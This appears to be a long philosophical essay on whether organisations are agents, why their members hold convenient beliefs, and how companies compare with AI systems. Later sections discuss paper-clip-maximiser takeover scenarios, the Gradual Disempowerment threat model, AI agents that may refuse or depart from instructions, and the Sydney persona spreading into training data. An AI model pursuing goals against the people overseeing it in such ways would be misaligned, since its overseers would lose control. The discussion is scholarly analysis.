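Consistent beliefs aren't enough to make a group an agent either. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, separates three things people can mean when they say that a group believes something:

- An aggregate attitude is a summary of what individuals think, such as the result of an opinion poll.
- A common attitude is one that every member holds, with common awareness among them that they do.
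- A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right.

Prices in a prediction market are an aggregate attitude. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, a contract pays one dollar if a given candidate wins. Suppose it costs 60 cents, and a contract that pays one dollar if the same candidate loses costs 30 cents. Anyone can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting a dollar, and traders who do this will push the prices up until they total a dollar. The market's "beliefs" become consistent, unlike the majority votes of the power station's safety committee. But List regards this consistency as a by-product of people chasing profit, and it doesn't make the market an agent.

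### People in roles

Kirk Ludwig thinks that corporations, too, can be explained without group agents. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) addresses the strongest reason for thinking otherwise, which is that a corporation keeps its goals even as its employees are replaced. Ludwig begins with what philosophers call status functions, which depend on collective acceptance. A banknote, for example, can do its job only because people collectively accept it as money. Some status functions also require the holder to act intentionally, and Ludwig calls these status roles. A treasurer has her role because others accept her in it, and she performs it by making decisions and signing documents.

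In his wider work, Ludwig also explains how a company can do something that seems to need a single agent, such as making a promise. When a lawyer enters a plea, it counts as the client's. Similarly, an authorised manager's signature on a letter to the regulator counts as the company's promise because everyone concerned accepts that it does. The manager's intentions and other people's acceptance are the only mental states involved.

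The same approach can account for the discursive dilemma, in which a group's official judgment contradicts what most of its members think. Chess players can explain why a position is checkmate from the rules and the moves, without ascribing a mind to the board. On this view, a station's official finding that its reactor must shut down likewise follows from rules, and people have agreed in advance to act on the result.

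Realists usually reply that explanations in terms of individuals miss general patterns. The power company with the expiring licence would apply for renewal whichever lawyers worked there, so an explanation about particular lawyers wouldn't help explain another company. This reply works against anyone who explains a company by listing its staff, but less well against Ludwig, who can say that whoever is licensing manager must renew the licence, and that others will replace anyone who doesn't. That explanation is just as general, and it ascribes goals only to people. But it requires the observer to know the company's posts and rules, which an outsider often doesn't.

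### The firm as a web of contracts

List cites the economic theory of the firm as evidence that agency is indispensable, but some of the economists who developed that theory disagreed. In "Theory of the Firm" (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling complained that most of the existing theory was really a theory of markets that treated the firm as a black box. They described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus" for contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. They thought a firm's behaviour, like a market's, was the outcome of many people's bargains. They wrote that we rarely make the mistake of treating the wheat market as a person but often make it with organisations.

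"Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains a company's behaviour through the incentives of the individuals involved. In its main example, a founder who owns all of a company bears the full cost of a luxury office, so he spends a dollar on it only if it is worth at least a dollar to him. If he sells 90 per cent of the shares but still runs the company, each dollar costs him 10 cents, and he will spend more. Investors can foresee this, so they offer less for the shares. The founder can get a higher price by agreeing in advance to audits and limits on his spending. The model explains the audits through the separate interests of the founder and the investors, though an observer might attribute them to the company's own desire to control costs.

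Convenient beliefs fit the same picture. Selection through low pay can give a nuclear operator a calm workforce that nobody had to want.

Contracts leave many decisions open, however. An engineer's contract in effect requires her to follow instructions, but it doesn't specify whether to shut down a reactor with a cracked pipe. The company therefore needs a procedure for deciding what to instruct her to do. Two companies with identical contracts and staff could reach opposite decisions because one has its committees vote on premises and the other on conclusions. So an account of the company as a web of contracts has to include its rules for making decisions, which brings that account close to Ludwig's.

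### Explaining a belief by its benefits

Both alternatives belong to a tradition called methodological individualism, which holds that social scientists should explain what groups do through the actions of individuals. Max Weber argued in the classic statement of this view, *Economy and Society* (1922), that sociologists should treat states, associations and companies only as ways of organising particular people's actions, because only individuals act in a way we can understand from the inside.

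Weber also made a point that people who quote him often omit: officials and citizens act on their idea of the state, so the idea can have powerful effects even if the state has no mind. An employee who thinks "the company expects us to be positive" may keep her doubts to herself, although no manager ever expected her to. Belief in a group agent can therefore shape what members say and think even if no such agent exists.

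The philosopher Jon Elster applied the individualist standard to explanations that cite benefits. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he argued that a group's habit can be explained by an unintended benefit only under strict conditions. Here they are with the example of nuclear staff who think their plant is safe:

- The habit produces the benefit. Staff who feel safe stay longer.
- The benefit is good for the group. The operator saves money when staff stay.
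- The people who produce the benefit don't intend it. The engineers aren't trying to save the operator money.
- Those who gain from it don't recognise where it comes from. The managers have no idea that confidence keeps staff from leaving.
- The benefit keeps the habit going, through some causal loop. For example, the money saved pays for the site tours that make new staff confident.

If the managers did know and acted on it, the explanation would be an ordinary one in terms of their intentions. Elster thought social scientists nearly always skipped the causal loop. They would find that some group gained from a practice and take that as the explanation. The best attempt he could find to supply the loop was Alchian's argument that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profit.

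G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's use of such explanations, replied that one can have good evidence that a benefit explains a practice before knowing how it does so. People can know that striking a match lights it without knowing about oxygen. But such evidence requires many cases in which the practice appeared where it would be beneficial and not elsewhere. Nobody has collected similar evidence for the beliefs of nuclear staff, and the agreement of one workforce at one plant is only a single case.

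### The purpose of a system

The British management theorist Stafford Beer coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", arguing that there is no point in saying that a system's purpose is something it "constantly fails to do". In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the slogan in "Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does". If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. He also complained that people mostly use the slogan to accuse institutions of intending their worst results.

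Readers who defended the slogan said that he had taken it too literally. They understood it as advice to stop excusing an institution by its stated mission when it has produced the same bad result for years and the people in charge know about it. This is good advice, but it doesn't distinguish between giving a problem low priority and wanting it to continue. If a power company learns that its staff underestimate a risk and does nothing, it has shown that correcting them is a low priority, but it may not want them to be wrong.

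To tell a goal from a by-product, it helps to ask how the organisation would respond if the result went away. If a drug could cure the remaining third of its patients, the hospital would buy it. If electric buses were as cheap and reliable as diesel ones, the bus company would have no reason to keep producing fumes. A regulator might make the power station add the missing box for trends to its inspection forms. If the managers then read the new entries and ordered repairs, the old form was probably just badly designed. If they cut the time allowed for each inspection until nobody filled in the box, they probably wanted the calm that the old form had produced.

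### Three rival predictions

Three explanations of convenient belief lead to different expectations about what happens when something disturbs it.

| | Someone blocks one route of influence | Members' incentives change | Conditions become unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation is an agent with the belief as a goal | It finds another route | It offers new incentives or uses another route | It adapts about as fast as it can make decisions |
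| Members only follow incentives | The belief weakens by whatever that route contributed | The belief fades | Beliefs follow whatever now pays |
| Useful habits survived by selection | The loss lasts until groups with other habits replace these | Little changes at first | Old habits continue even where they do harm |

Suppose that 80 per cent of a power station's staff think it is safe, and that the figure would be 60 per cent without an induction course that presents only reassuring facts. A regulator bans the course. If the figure falls to 60 per cent among new staff and stays there, the course was raising it, but nothing at the station was acting to keep it at 80 per cent. If the figure climbs back to 80 per cent while spending on site tours and family days doubles, something at the station was acting to keep it there.

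Only some of the evidence in earlier sections bears on this question. White workers who left a trade union kept the more tolerant views they had acquired, although they had nothing more to gain from them at work. This counts against explaining their views by incentives alone. In the Philippines, the religious belief produced by a charity's lessons faded within two years, and the charity seems to have had no further means of sustaining it.

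Thompson Products, a Cleveland maker of engine parts whose history Sanford Jacoby recounts in *Modern Manors* (1997), is a case in which someone did block a route. Its managers wanted workers to see outside unions as unnecessary, and in 1934 the company set up an employees' association. The following year the Wagner Act prohibited employers from dominating their workers' unions, and the Supreme Court upheld the act in April 1937. Soon afterwards, with the managers' encouragement, a nominally independent union replaced the association. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, later found that the managers dominated this union too, and another in-house union followed it. Frederick Crawford, the company's president, also made his case to the workers directly. The United Auto Workers tried repeatedly to win over workers at the main Cleveland plants but failed.

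These changes happened too fast for selection to explain easily, and they look much more like the pursuit of a goal. A company that had merely inherited a useful habit would have lost it when the law changed.

It is less informative about what the workers believed. Some may have thought an outside union would harm them, while others may have calculated that they could get similar pay without union dues, or been afraid to vote for an outside union. If support for the in-house union rested on that calculation, it should have collapsed once the company became less generous, so testing this would require a period of worse pay.

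The case also does not show that the company was an agent in any sense that Ludwig would reject. Crawford and his personnel managers knew what they wanted and looked for new ways to get it. People who follow incentives will also find a new route if the reward remains, as taxpayers do when a government closes a loophole. The route-blocking test can therefore show that somebody is pursuing a goal without showing who. To attribute the goal to the company itself, we would want to see the search continue under managers who had never met Crawford, had no personal stake in the matter and were simply applying the company's policy. Even then, Ludwig would say that they were people doing what their roles required.

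### A formal test of collective intent

Some researchers have tried to define mathematically when a set of agents acts as one. A review under a post by Kulveit, which calls for a mathematical theory of superagents, proposes a toy model. It starts with a single agent:

- D is the set of decisions the agent can make.
- W is the set of ways the world might be.
- O is the set of possible outcomes.
- G(d, w) gives the probability of each outcome if the agent makes decision d in world w.

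An observer sees the agent make a decision, d*. The agent counts as having intended it if the observer can find a belief and a utility function that would make d* the single best choice. The belief, ζ(d), gives the probability of each world and can depend on the decision. The utility function, u, says how good each outcome is. So d* must be the only decision that maximises:

E[u(o)], where w is drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w)

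To apply this to a group, A, the model treats everyone in it as one decision-maker and everyone outside it as part of the world:

D_A = every combination of decisions that members of A can make

W_A = every combination of decisions that outsiders can make, together with every state in W

The group has collective intent if its combined decision passes the same test.

The example in the review has two people, who each choose heads, tails or tossing a fair coin. Suppose that both toss. Each of them could have intended this individually. Imagine that one of them wants the two results to match, as in the game of matching pennies, and expects the other to outguess any fixed choice:

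| Her decision | What she expects the other to do | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Choose tails | 0 |
| Tails | Choose heads | 0 |
| Toss | Toss | 1/2 |

Tossing is her only best choice, so she passes. The other person passes too if he wants the results to differ and expects her to copy any fixed choice he makes.

As a pair, they fail. If both toss, each of the four results (two heads, two tails, or one of each in either order) has a probability of a quarter, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities, which can't be higher than the highest of them. Whatever the pair wanted, it could have done at least as well by choosing the best result, so tossing is never the single best decision. If both choose heads, though, the pair passes, because an observer can suppose that it wanted two heads. Of the nine combinations of decisions, only the four without a coin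 toss count as collectively intended.

The model captures the idea that people can each act for good reasons while the group has no goal that its behaviour serves. But the model, which the review itself calls "extremely simplistic", counts far too many things as having intent. Two strangers in different cities who each put a coin down heads up would have collective intent, because an observer can invent a desire for two heads. Dennett's lectern, to which an observer can attribute a desire to stay put, would pass the single-agent version if we counted it as making any decisions.

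It would help if the observer had to name the goal in advance and watched more than one decision. If only one of the four results fits the goal each time, two people choosing at random would reach that result ten times in a row only about once in a million tries. Watching several decisions also comes closer to Pettit's test, which concerns what a group does across many situations.

Researchers who study AI have developed similar measures. In "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024), MacDermott and colleagues score a system by how much better one can predict its decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. When each decision has four options, a system that always takes the one that best serves the goal scores 2 bits per decision. A system that does so 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other three scores about 1, and one that ignores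 the goal scores 0. In "Discovering Agents" (2022), Kenton and colleagues proposed that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently, which is close to the route-blocking test.

Applying such a measure to a company would require a list of the options it had at each point, including those that nobody wrote down. It would also not settle the dispute with Ludwig, because he can accept that a high score shows the company's decisions serve a goal and still hold that only the people making those decisions have a goal.

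### A company

A large power company easily passes Pettit's tests, because it has procedures for situations it hasn't met and they survive changes of staff. Whether it also aims to make its staff believe something depends on the company. One could look in its plans for a target, such as a staff survey score, and for a budget to raise that score and a record of what managers did when it fell. List could reasonably call such a target a motivational state of the company.

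How much we gain by treating an organisation as an agent depends on what we know about it. An outsider who has never seen a company's organisation chart will predict its behaviour better by treating it as an agent. A historian with the minutes, emails and pay records can say who wanted what, and will seldom need to mention what the company wanted. Premise 1 of List's argument is therefore more plausible for the outsider than for the historian. But if we no longer need to treat the company as an agent once we learn more, the outsider's need to do so is a weak reason to think that it really has a mind.

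### A church with a hierarchy

The pope is authorised to speak for the Catholic Church, which has rules for replacing him. In 1966 most members of a papal commission on birth control favoured relaxing the ban on contraception. Pope Paul VI rejected their advice two years later, partly because it departed from what the Church had always taught. Like Pettit's committees, he was keeping a new judgment consistent with old ones. A pope therefore isn't simply a dictator using an organisation for his own ends.

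The Church also plainly wanted its members to accept its teaching against contraception. But in a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 8 per cent of American Catholics said using contraceptives was morally wrong. An organisation can be as good a candidate for agency as any and state openly what its members should believe, yet still fail to persuade most of them.

Catholics in Prussia, by contrast, became more united in the 1870s, when the government tried to break the Church's influence. It took school inspection away from the clergy, expelled the Jesuits, and imprisoned or drove out most of the bishops. Catholic newspapers and associations multiplied, and the vote for the Catholic Centre Party roughly doubled between 1871 and 1874. The state had disabled much of the hierarchy, and parish priests and lay Catholics did a lot of this work. The result resembles an agent finding new means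 of influence after losing the old ones, but people who are already loyal, and angry at how their church is being treated, can create those means without anyone directing them.

### A leaderless movement

Occupy Wall Street, which camped in a New York park for two months in 2011 to protest against economic inequality, had no leaders and made decisions in an assembly open to anyone who turned up. It published a list of grievances but never agreed on a list of demands. If Congress had offered a tax on financial transactions in return for an end to the protest, we couldn't have predicted from how the movement was organised whether it would accept.

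The protesters did share convictions, above all that the richest 1 per cent had gained at everyone else's expense, and they knew they shared them. In List's terms this was a common attitude, which doesn't require a group agent. He likewise denies that workers on strike are a group agent. If the conviction also helped keep the movement going, the explanation has to lie in who came to the park and what they heard from each other there.

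Agency may still be a matter of degree. A commenter under Kulveit's post suggests placing humans near the top of a scale, with corporations, countries and mobs somewhat lower. Occupy's assembly could agree on rules for the camp, which a crowd can't do. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York a year after the police cleared the park, many of the same people organised relief under the name Occupy Sandy. The movement had no procedure that gave them the task, but they still had each other's phone numbers and decided to help.

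## How far organisations resemble AI agents

Companies and AI systems can both make decisions that no individual person made and that have serious consequences. List therefore treats them as two kinds of non-human agent that raise similar moral and legal problems. Both a power company and a driverless car can meet his conditions for agency. He suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. People design companies, as they do AI systems, although a company's working parts are people.

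List also compares the tests for organisations and AI agents. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether an observer could tell its answers from a person's. Dennett's intentional stance also relies on an observer's judgment, and neither test involves examining internal workings.

The law holds companies responsible for what they do, and List tentatively argues by analogy that some AI systems might one day bear responsibility and hold limited rights too. Until then, he says, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have built them to act on moral considerations, or if someone else has taken on the liability.

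### Companies as slow AIs

Other writers use the comparison as a warning. Nick Bostrom imagined an AI, told to make as many paper clips as possible, that takes over the world's resources and decides that people are in its way. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, argues that companies already behave like this, with profit in place of paper clips. He cites the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who called companies "slow AIs". Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, argued in a 2017 essay that technology executives who fear a superintelligent AI are picturing a machine that behaves like their own companies.

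In theory, a company's directors and executives can restrain it. O'Reilly thinks they often fail because the company pays them in share options, which gives them the same goal as the company. His examples include Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors. Share options might also produce motivated belief, so that an executive who stands to gain from a drug sees no reason to restrain the company.

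O'Reilly picked companies that did harm, so his examples can't show how often the pursuit of profit causes harm. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, points out that people who accept the comparison draw conflicting lessons from it. Some conclude that governments should control companies much more tightly. Others say that companies have made people far richer, so a misaligned superintelligence may not be so bad. Still others hope that the methods we use to control companies will work on AI. All these conclusions depend on companies being superintelligent in the relevant sense.

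### Superintelligent at some things

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* examines that claim one ability at a time. Companies do best at work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. AISafety.info adds that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

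Miles uses a simple model to show how much a company gains by asking more people for ideas. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the company always picks the best one. The best of ten ideas will average about 131, the best of a hundred about 150 and of a thousand about 165. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10.) Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller improvement than the last.

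As Miles says, even this is too generous because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. If half the variation in quality came from things all staff share, such as training, the best of a thousand ideas would average only about 146. Hiring people who think alike makes this worse. Managers also have to recognise the best idea when they hear it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that a commentator thought was a mistake. A company playing that game would probably have rejected the move if an employee had suggested it.

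Hiring more people doesn't make a company think faster. A company can get through a lot of work in a year, but it can't react faster than the people who make its decisions. Miles compares it to a computer disk sent by post, which delivers a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks companies' slowness is a large part of why governments can control them at all.

Companies also make mistakes that individuals can foresee. Arbital notes that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, which suggests investors judged the decision better than the company did. Internal prediction markets like Google's might help, but very few companies run them, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

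A company also can't do much to make itself more intelligent. It can train and reorganise its staff, but it can't redesign their brains, and attempts to improve how it thinks often just produce more bureaucracy. A machine that could rewrite its own algorithms might use each improvement to help it find the next one.

### Members who can refuse

The people in a company don't all want the same thing. An executive may reject a profitable plan for fear of going to prison, and laws that punish managers personally rely on this fear. Companies also pursue instrumental goals such as survival only sometimes, because there are limits to what directors and employees will do for them.

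Arbital describes a hypothetical board of directors with a button that would turn everything, including the directors, into paper clips. The directors would press it only in barely conceivable circumstances. Companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once, whereas a paper clip maximiser would have nobody inside it who might object.

How much protection this offers depends on what the members believe. Many people at tobacco companies could have refused to sell cigarettes, yet they sold them for decades. People refuse to do what they think is terrible, so staff who believe their product is harmless have no reason to refuse. Anything that makes members' beliefs more convenient for a company therefore makes refusal less likely. A fairly ordinary false belief is enough to keep a dangerous valve in service, though it would take an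 extraordinary one to get the directors to press the button.

### AI systems in 2026

Arbital and Miles compare companies with a hypothetical machine. Arbital defines its paper clip maximiser as perfectly coordinated and wanting to kill all its opponents, so these two contrasts with companies are not evidence about real systems. The other contrasts apply to the AI systems of 2026 to varying degrees.

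AI agents are clearly faster than organisations at many tasks. A language model can draft in seconds a report that would take an employee a morning, and its operator can run thousands of copies at once. AI agents also have some advantage in self-improvement, because developers use their current models to help build the next ones, whereas no company can use its staff to design better human brains. But people still decide what to build, and they pay for the computers.

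Groups of AI agents don't coordinate perfectly. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) studies groups that developers have arranged like an office, with planners, solvers, reviewers and managers. These agents lose information when they hand over work, treat summaries as authoritative and can reach a consensus that reflects shared errors. In simulations and in trials with language models, groups that imitated human teams often did worse than groups whose agents worked from a shared record.

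March and Simon described how people in organisations leave out doubts and evidence when they summarise information for others. AI agents do the same when they shorten reports. An employee may leave out a doubt for fear of annoying the boss, but an AI agent has no career to protect, so the need to summarise can be enough to cause the omission.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose we apply Miles's numbers to a thousand AI agents, and 90 per cent of the variation in the quality of their ideas is common to all of them. Their best idea will average about 120, no better than the best from four people who think independently.

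AI agents differ most from employees in why they do their jobs. An employee who reviews contracts may care about her profession and her reputation. On Liu's account, an AI agent reviews contracts because its instructions, tools and permissions produce that behaviour. Its operators can copy or reset it with few social consequences. It may still refuse a request or depart from its instructions, but they would deal with that by changing its training or permissions, without needing to convince it that the company does good work.

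### Markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also compare AI to human institutions, but on grounds other than agency. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they call the usual debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They think such models are better understood as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and place them alongside writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

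A market can pool people's knowledge without being an agent or having goals. The price of wheat reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and demand, and a baker can act on it without meeting any of them. Similarly, a language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into a form that people can query. Cosma Shalizi (CRS, 2025) describes language models as a new form of information retrieval rather than as minds.

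This is close to Jensen and Meckling's view of firms. If both views are right, a company and an AI model are alike in that neither is an agent.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their argument is more convincing for a model on its own than for the systems that developers build from it. A model that only answers questions resembles a library. If a developer gives the same model a goal, some tools and a way to check its progress, the resulting system may adapt to new obstacles as well as Pettit's bottle-righting robot does. It could then pass his test of purposive flexibility, even though it pursues a goal set by someone else, as employees do for much of their time.

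The comparison with bureaucracies is still useful for thinking about belief, because an AI system can influence what people believe without wanting to. If staff get most of their information from its summaries, omissions could mislead them as easily as the inspection form with no box for trends could.

### Agents made of agents

If companies and some AI systems are both agents, a single theory might cover them. It would also have to cover mixtures, such as a company whose departments contain people and AI agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety needs a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, and says he knows of no good one. He compares this gap to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood parts of the subject but nobody had a common language for it.

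Kulveit wants the theory to meet several requirements:

- A group and its members are the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent and can't go on to join a larger group.
- Each level can have its own beliefs. A power station could treat a pipe as cracked while an engineer there thinks it is sound.
- Each level can have goals about the others, such as a company's goal of having loyal employees.
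- The theory can describe conflict between levels, including cases in which a group gains agency at its members' expense.

Existing theories meet only some of these requirements. Kulveit says that Cartesian frames, a framework by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, can represent an agent's actions but are less suited to beliefs and goals. He finds active inference, a theory from neuroscience, more promising. It treats goals as a kind of belief that an agent makes true by acting, so it can describe beliefs, goals and actions in the same terms. In its hierarchical versions, higher levels send predictions down and lower levels send back corrections. This structure might represent how a company and its employees influence each other.

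Kulveit also wants to define what it means for a group to be kind to its members. He applies the same idea to how people handle their own conflicting desires, which some suppress and others settle by compromise. A group needn't be more powerful than its members to count as a superagent. His example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much.

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a more specific structure in which an agent's goals are smaller agents that bargain with one another. He suggests that companies and countries work in a similar way. The United States, for example, began as a coalition of states and has had to balance their rights against the advantages of central power ever since.

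Ngo's later work explains what he thinks is wrong with the standard way of combining agents. Economists often assume that a rational agent maximises expected utility. John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group of such agents can itself be one only if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose that Alice and Bob each care only about how much of a cake they get. If Alice gets a share x, the group maximises:

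W = ax + b(1 − x)

Here a and b are the weights on Alice's and Bob's interests. If a is larger than b, Alice gets the whole cake, and if b is larger, Bob does. If the weights are equal, every division is as good as any other, so the group can't prefer a fair one, and even a tiny bribe could persuade it to give the whole cake to one of them.

A critic replied that such people might agree to exactly this. If they don't yet know whose cake will be cheaper to provide, both can expect more cake from a deal that gives everything to the person whose cake is cheaper. Ngo answered that the deal would encourage both to lie about the costs, and that the loser would want to break it.

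Moen's objection about strategic voting raised the same problem. Ngo therefore wants members to bargain over procedures that give them good reason to be honest and keep their word. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose. In a larger coalition, the members could bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out a plan and vote on what to aim for. The betting prices would serve as the group's beliefs and the votes as its goals. Ngo suggests deciding the votes by picking a ballot at random, so that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A member who votes insincerely then only raises the chance of a result he likes less, unless he has traded his vote with someone.

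Kulveit sets out what a theory should be able to describe, including groups that treat their members badly, while Ngo tries to work out how agents could combine on terms they would all accept. So far, this makes Ngo's approach less useful for explaining how organisations influence belief. In his account, bargaining can change the member agents' goals over time, but he focuses on how those agents keep their influence. A cult that makes its members willing to be used is closer to the cases Kulveit wants to describe. Ngo calls his own work vague and tentative, and no theory that meets Kulveit's requirements seems to have won general acceptance.

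### When institutions need people less

The comparisons so far treat organisations and AI agents as separate things. But organisations are also starting to use AI agents in place of some of their members. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could slowly cost people control of their institutions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument runs as follows:

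1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people's interests, though far from perfectly.
2. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is also because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight.
3. If AI systems do most of the work, institutions will need people less. People will also find it harder to steer them, since a strike achieves little against an employer that can do without the strikers.
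4. Losses in one area make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore depend on people both as workers and as customers, and most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. States have also depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers gave their subjects more of a say partly because they needed taxes and soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI companies' profits would have less reason to give people a say.

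Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that the paper gives no real argument that AI systems would join forces against people. Chinese and American systems, for example, seem unlikely to cooperate much. But the paper's argument doesn't depend on cooperation, because workers can lose their bargaining power when thousands of rival companies independently replace their staff. *Gradual Empowerment?* raises a stronger objection when it asks why widely available AI and widespread human ownership wouldn't keep power divided.

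*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappear, income will go to whoever owns the machines, and by default those owners are people. It therefore concludes that power is more likely to be concentrated in a few people than lost by everyone. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and if their AI systems were honest, they would get warnings in time to cooperate. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but people who own little could still lose theirs.

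Other critics think that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out protest and political conflict. People may also react in advance to what they expect AI to do, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to undermine it. Timing probably matters most, because workers can win lasting laws if they organise while their employers still need them, but will lose their main source of bargaining power once they are replaceable.

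### Fewer members to persuade

In all of these outcomes except successful resistance, most people's work becomes less valuable to organisations, so organisations would seem to have less reason to care what their members believe. In the earlier example, the favourable beliefs of 400 engineers save their power station 6 million a year. If AI systems took over nine-tenths of the work, the same beliefs among the remaining 40 engineers would save only 600,000. A programme of site tours and family days costing 1 million a year would then no longer be worth paying for.

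However, each remaining engineer might become more important. If only a few people can shut the reactor down or report a fault to the regulator, the station has a lot to gain from each of them holding beliefs that suit it. It could choose them from many applicants, so it might rely more on selection and less on persuasion.

The station would still need the public's consent. Neighbours can object to a new reactor, and voters can elect a government that closes the old ones. Companies might therefore put less effort into persuading staff and more into persuading outsiders, but that would leave fewer sincere employees to talk to the neighbours.

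Churches and movements would find it harder to replace their members with AI, because a congregation offers human company and a march needs people to turn up. But their doctrines may come to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a belief which badly harmed its followers used to die out with them, as the Shakers' celibacy nearly did. AI systems can now pass on ideas too. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the data used to train later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, and a harmful doctrine that spread in the same way could outlast the people it harmed.

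## How much weight to give insiders' judgments: the case of AI companies

An engineer who has worked at a nuclear power station for ten years may realise that she would probably think it was safe even if it weren't. She applied because she already liked the industry, her salary depends on it, and most of what she knows about the plant comes from colleagues. None of this shows that the plant is dangerous, but she and any neighbour who asks her opinion have to decide how far to trust her judgment.

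Staff at AI companies are in a similar position. They know more than anyone else about systems the public hasn't seen yet, and they have also joined, stayed at and been paid by the companies that build those systems.

### Twins who disagree

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using beliefs that people get from their upbringing. G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family and stayed a firm egalitarian, discussed it in his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. He imagined identical twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet, neither has an argument that the other hasn't heard. Each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's religion if she had grown up in her sister's home. Cohen thought this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions.

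His argument has three premises:

1. It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than a rival thing when you know you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival thing.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because they were raised to, and not because anyone gave them better grounds than the other side has.

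It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen wasn't sure that the argument was sound, because we don't normally think such people are irrational, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay with the same title as the lecture, Boot argues that the reasoning is fallacious.

The argument doesn't threaten every belief that people owe to their upbringing. Someone raised to think the earth is round can point to far better evidence than a flat-earther has. The engineer might also claim better evidence, since she has read the plant's safety analysis and her neighbour hasn't. Cohen considered a similar defence, that people know the case for their own side in more depth. He answered that this doesn't help someone who has no reason to think the other side knows its own case less well. So the engineer has a good reply to her neighbour, but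 not to a former colleague who read the same analysis and resigned over it.

### When the origin of a belief matters

A common objection to discounting insiders' judgments because of where they work is that all such arguments commit the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it. In 1941 C. S. Lewis mocked a version of this fallacy as "Bulverism", which is assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining why he made the mistake. Saying that an engineer only thinks a plant is safe because it pays her would be Bulverism if nobody had shown that the plant was unsafe.

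The objection is correct about the plant. A stopped clock that shows three o'clock gives us no reason to think it isn't three, but once we know the clock has stopped, we should no longer rely on it for the time. Similarly, finding out how a person came to believe something can show that their judgment is unreliable.

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) distinguishes what causes a belief from what supports it. For example, he thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. That memory both causes his belief and supports it. A salary might cause a belief without supporting it.

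Vavova (2016) reports in *Irrelevant Influences* that White thinks learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief should trouble us only because it draws attention to something else, such as disagreement. She discusses the case of Cohen, who in 1961 chose to study philosophy at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted a distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on how the world is. Harvard students mostly rejected it, though they knew the same arguments. On White's view, Cohen's problem was that equally clever people disagreed with him.

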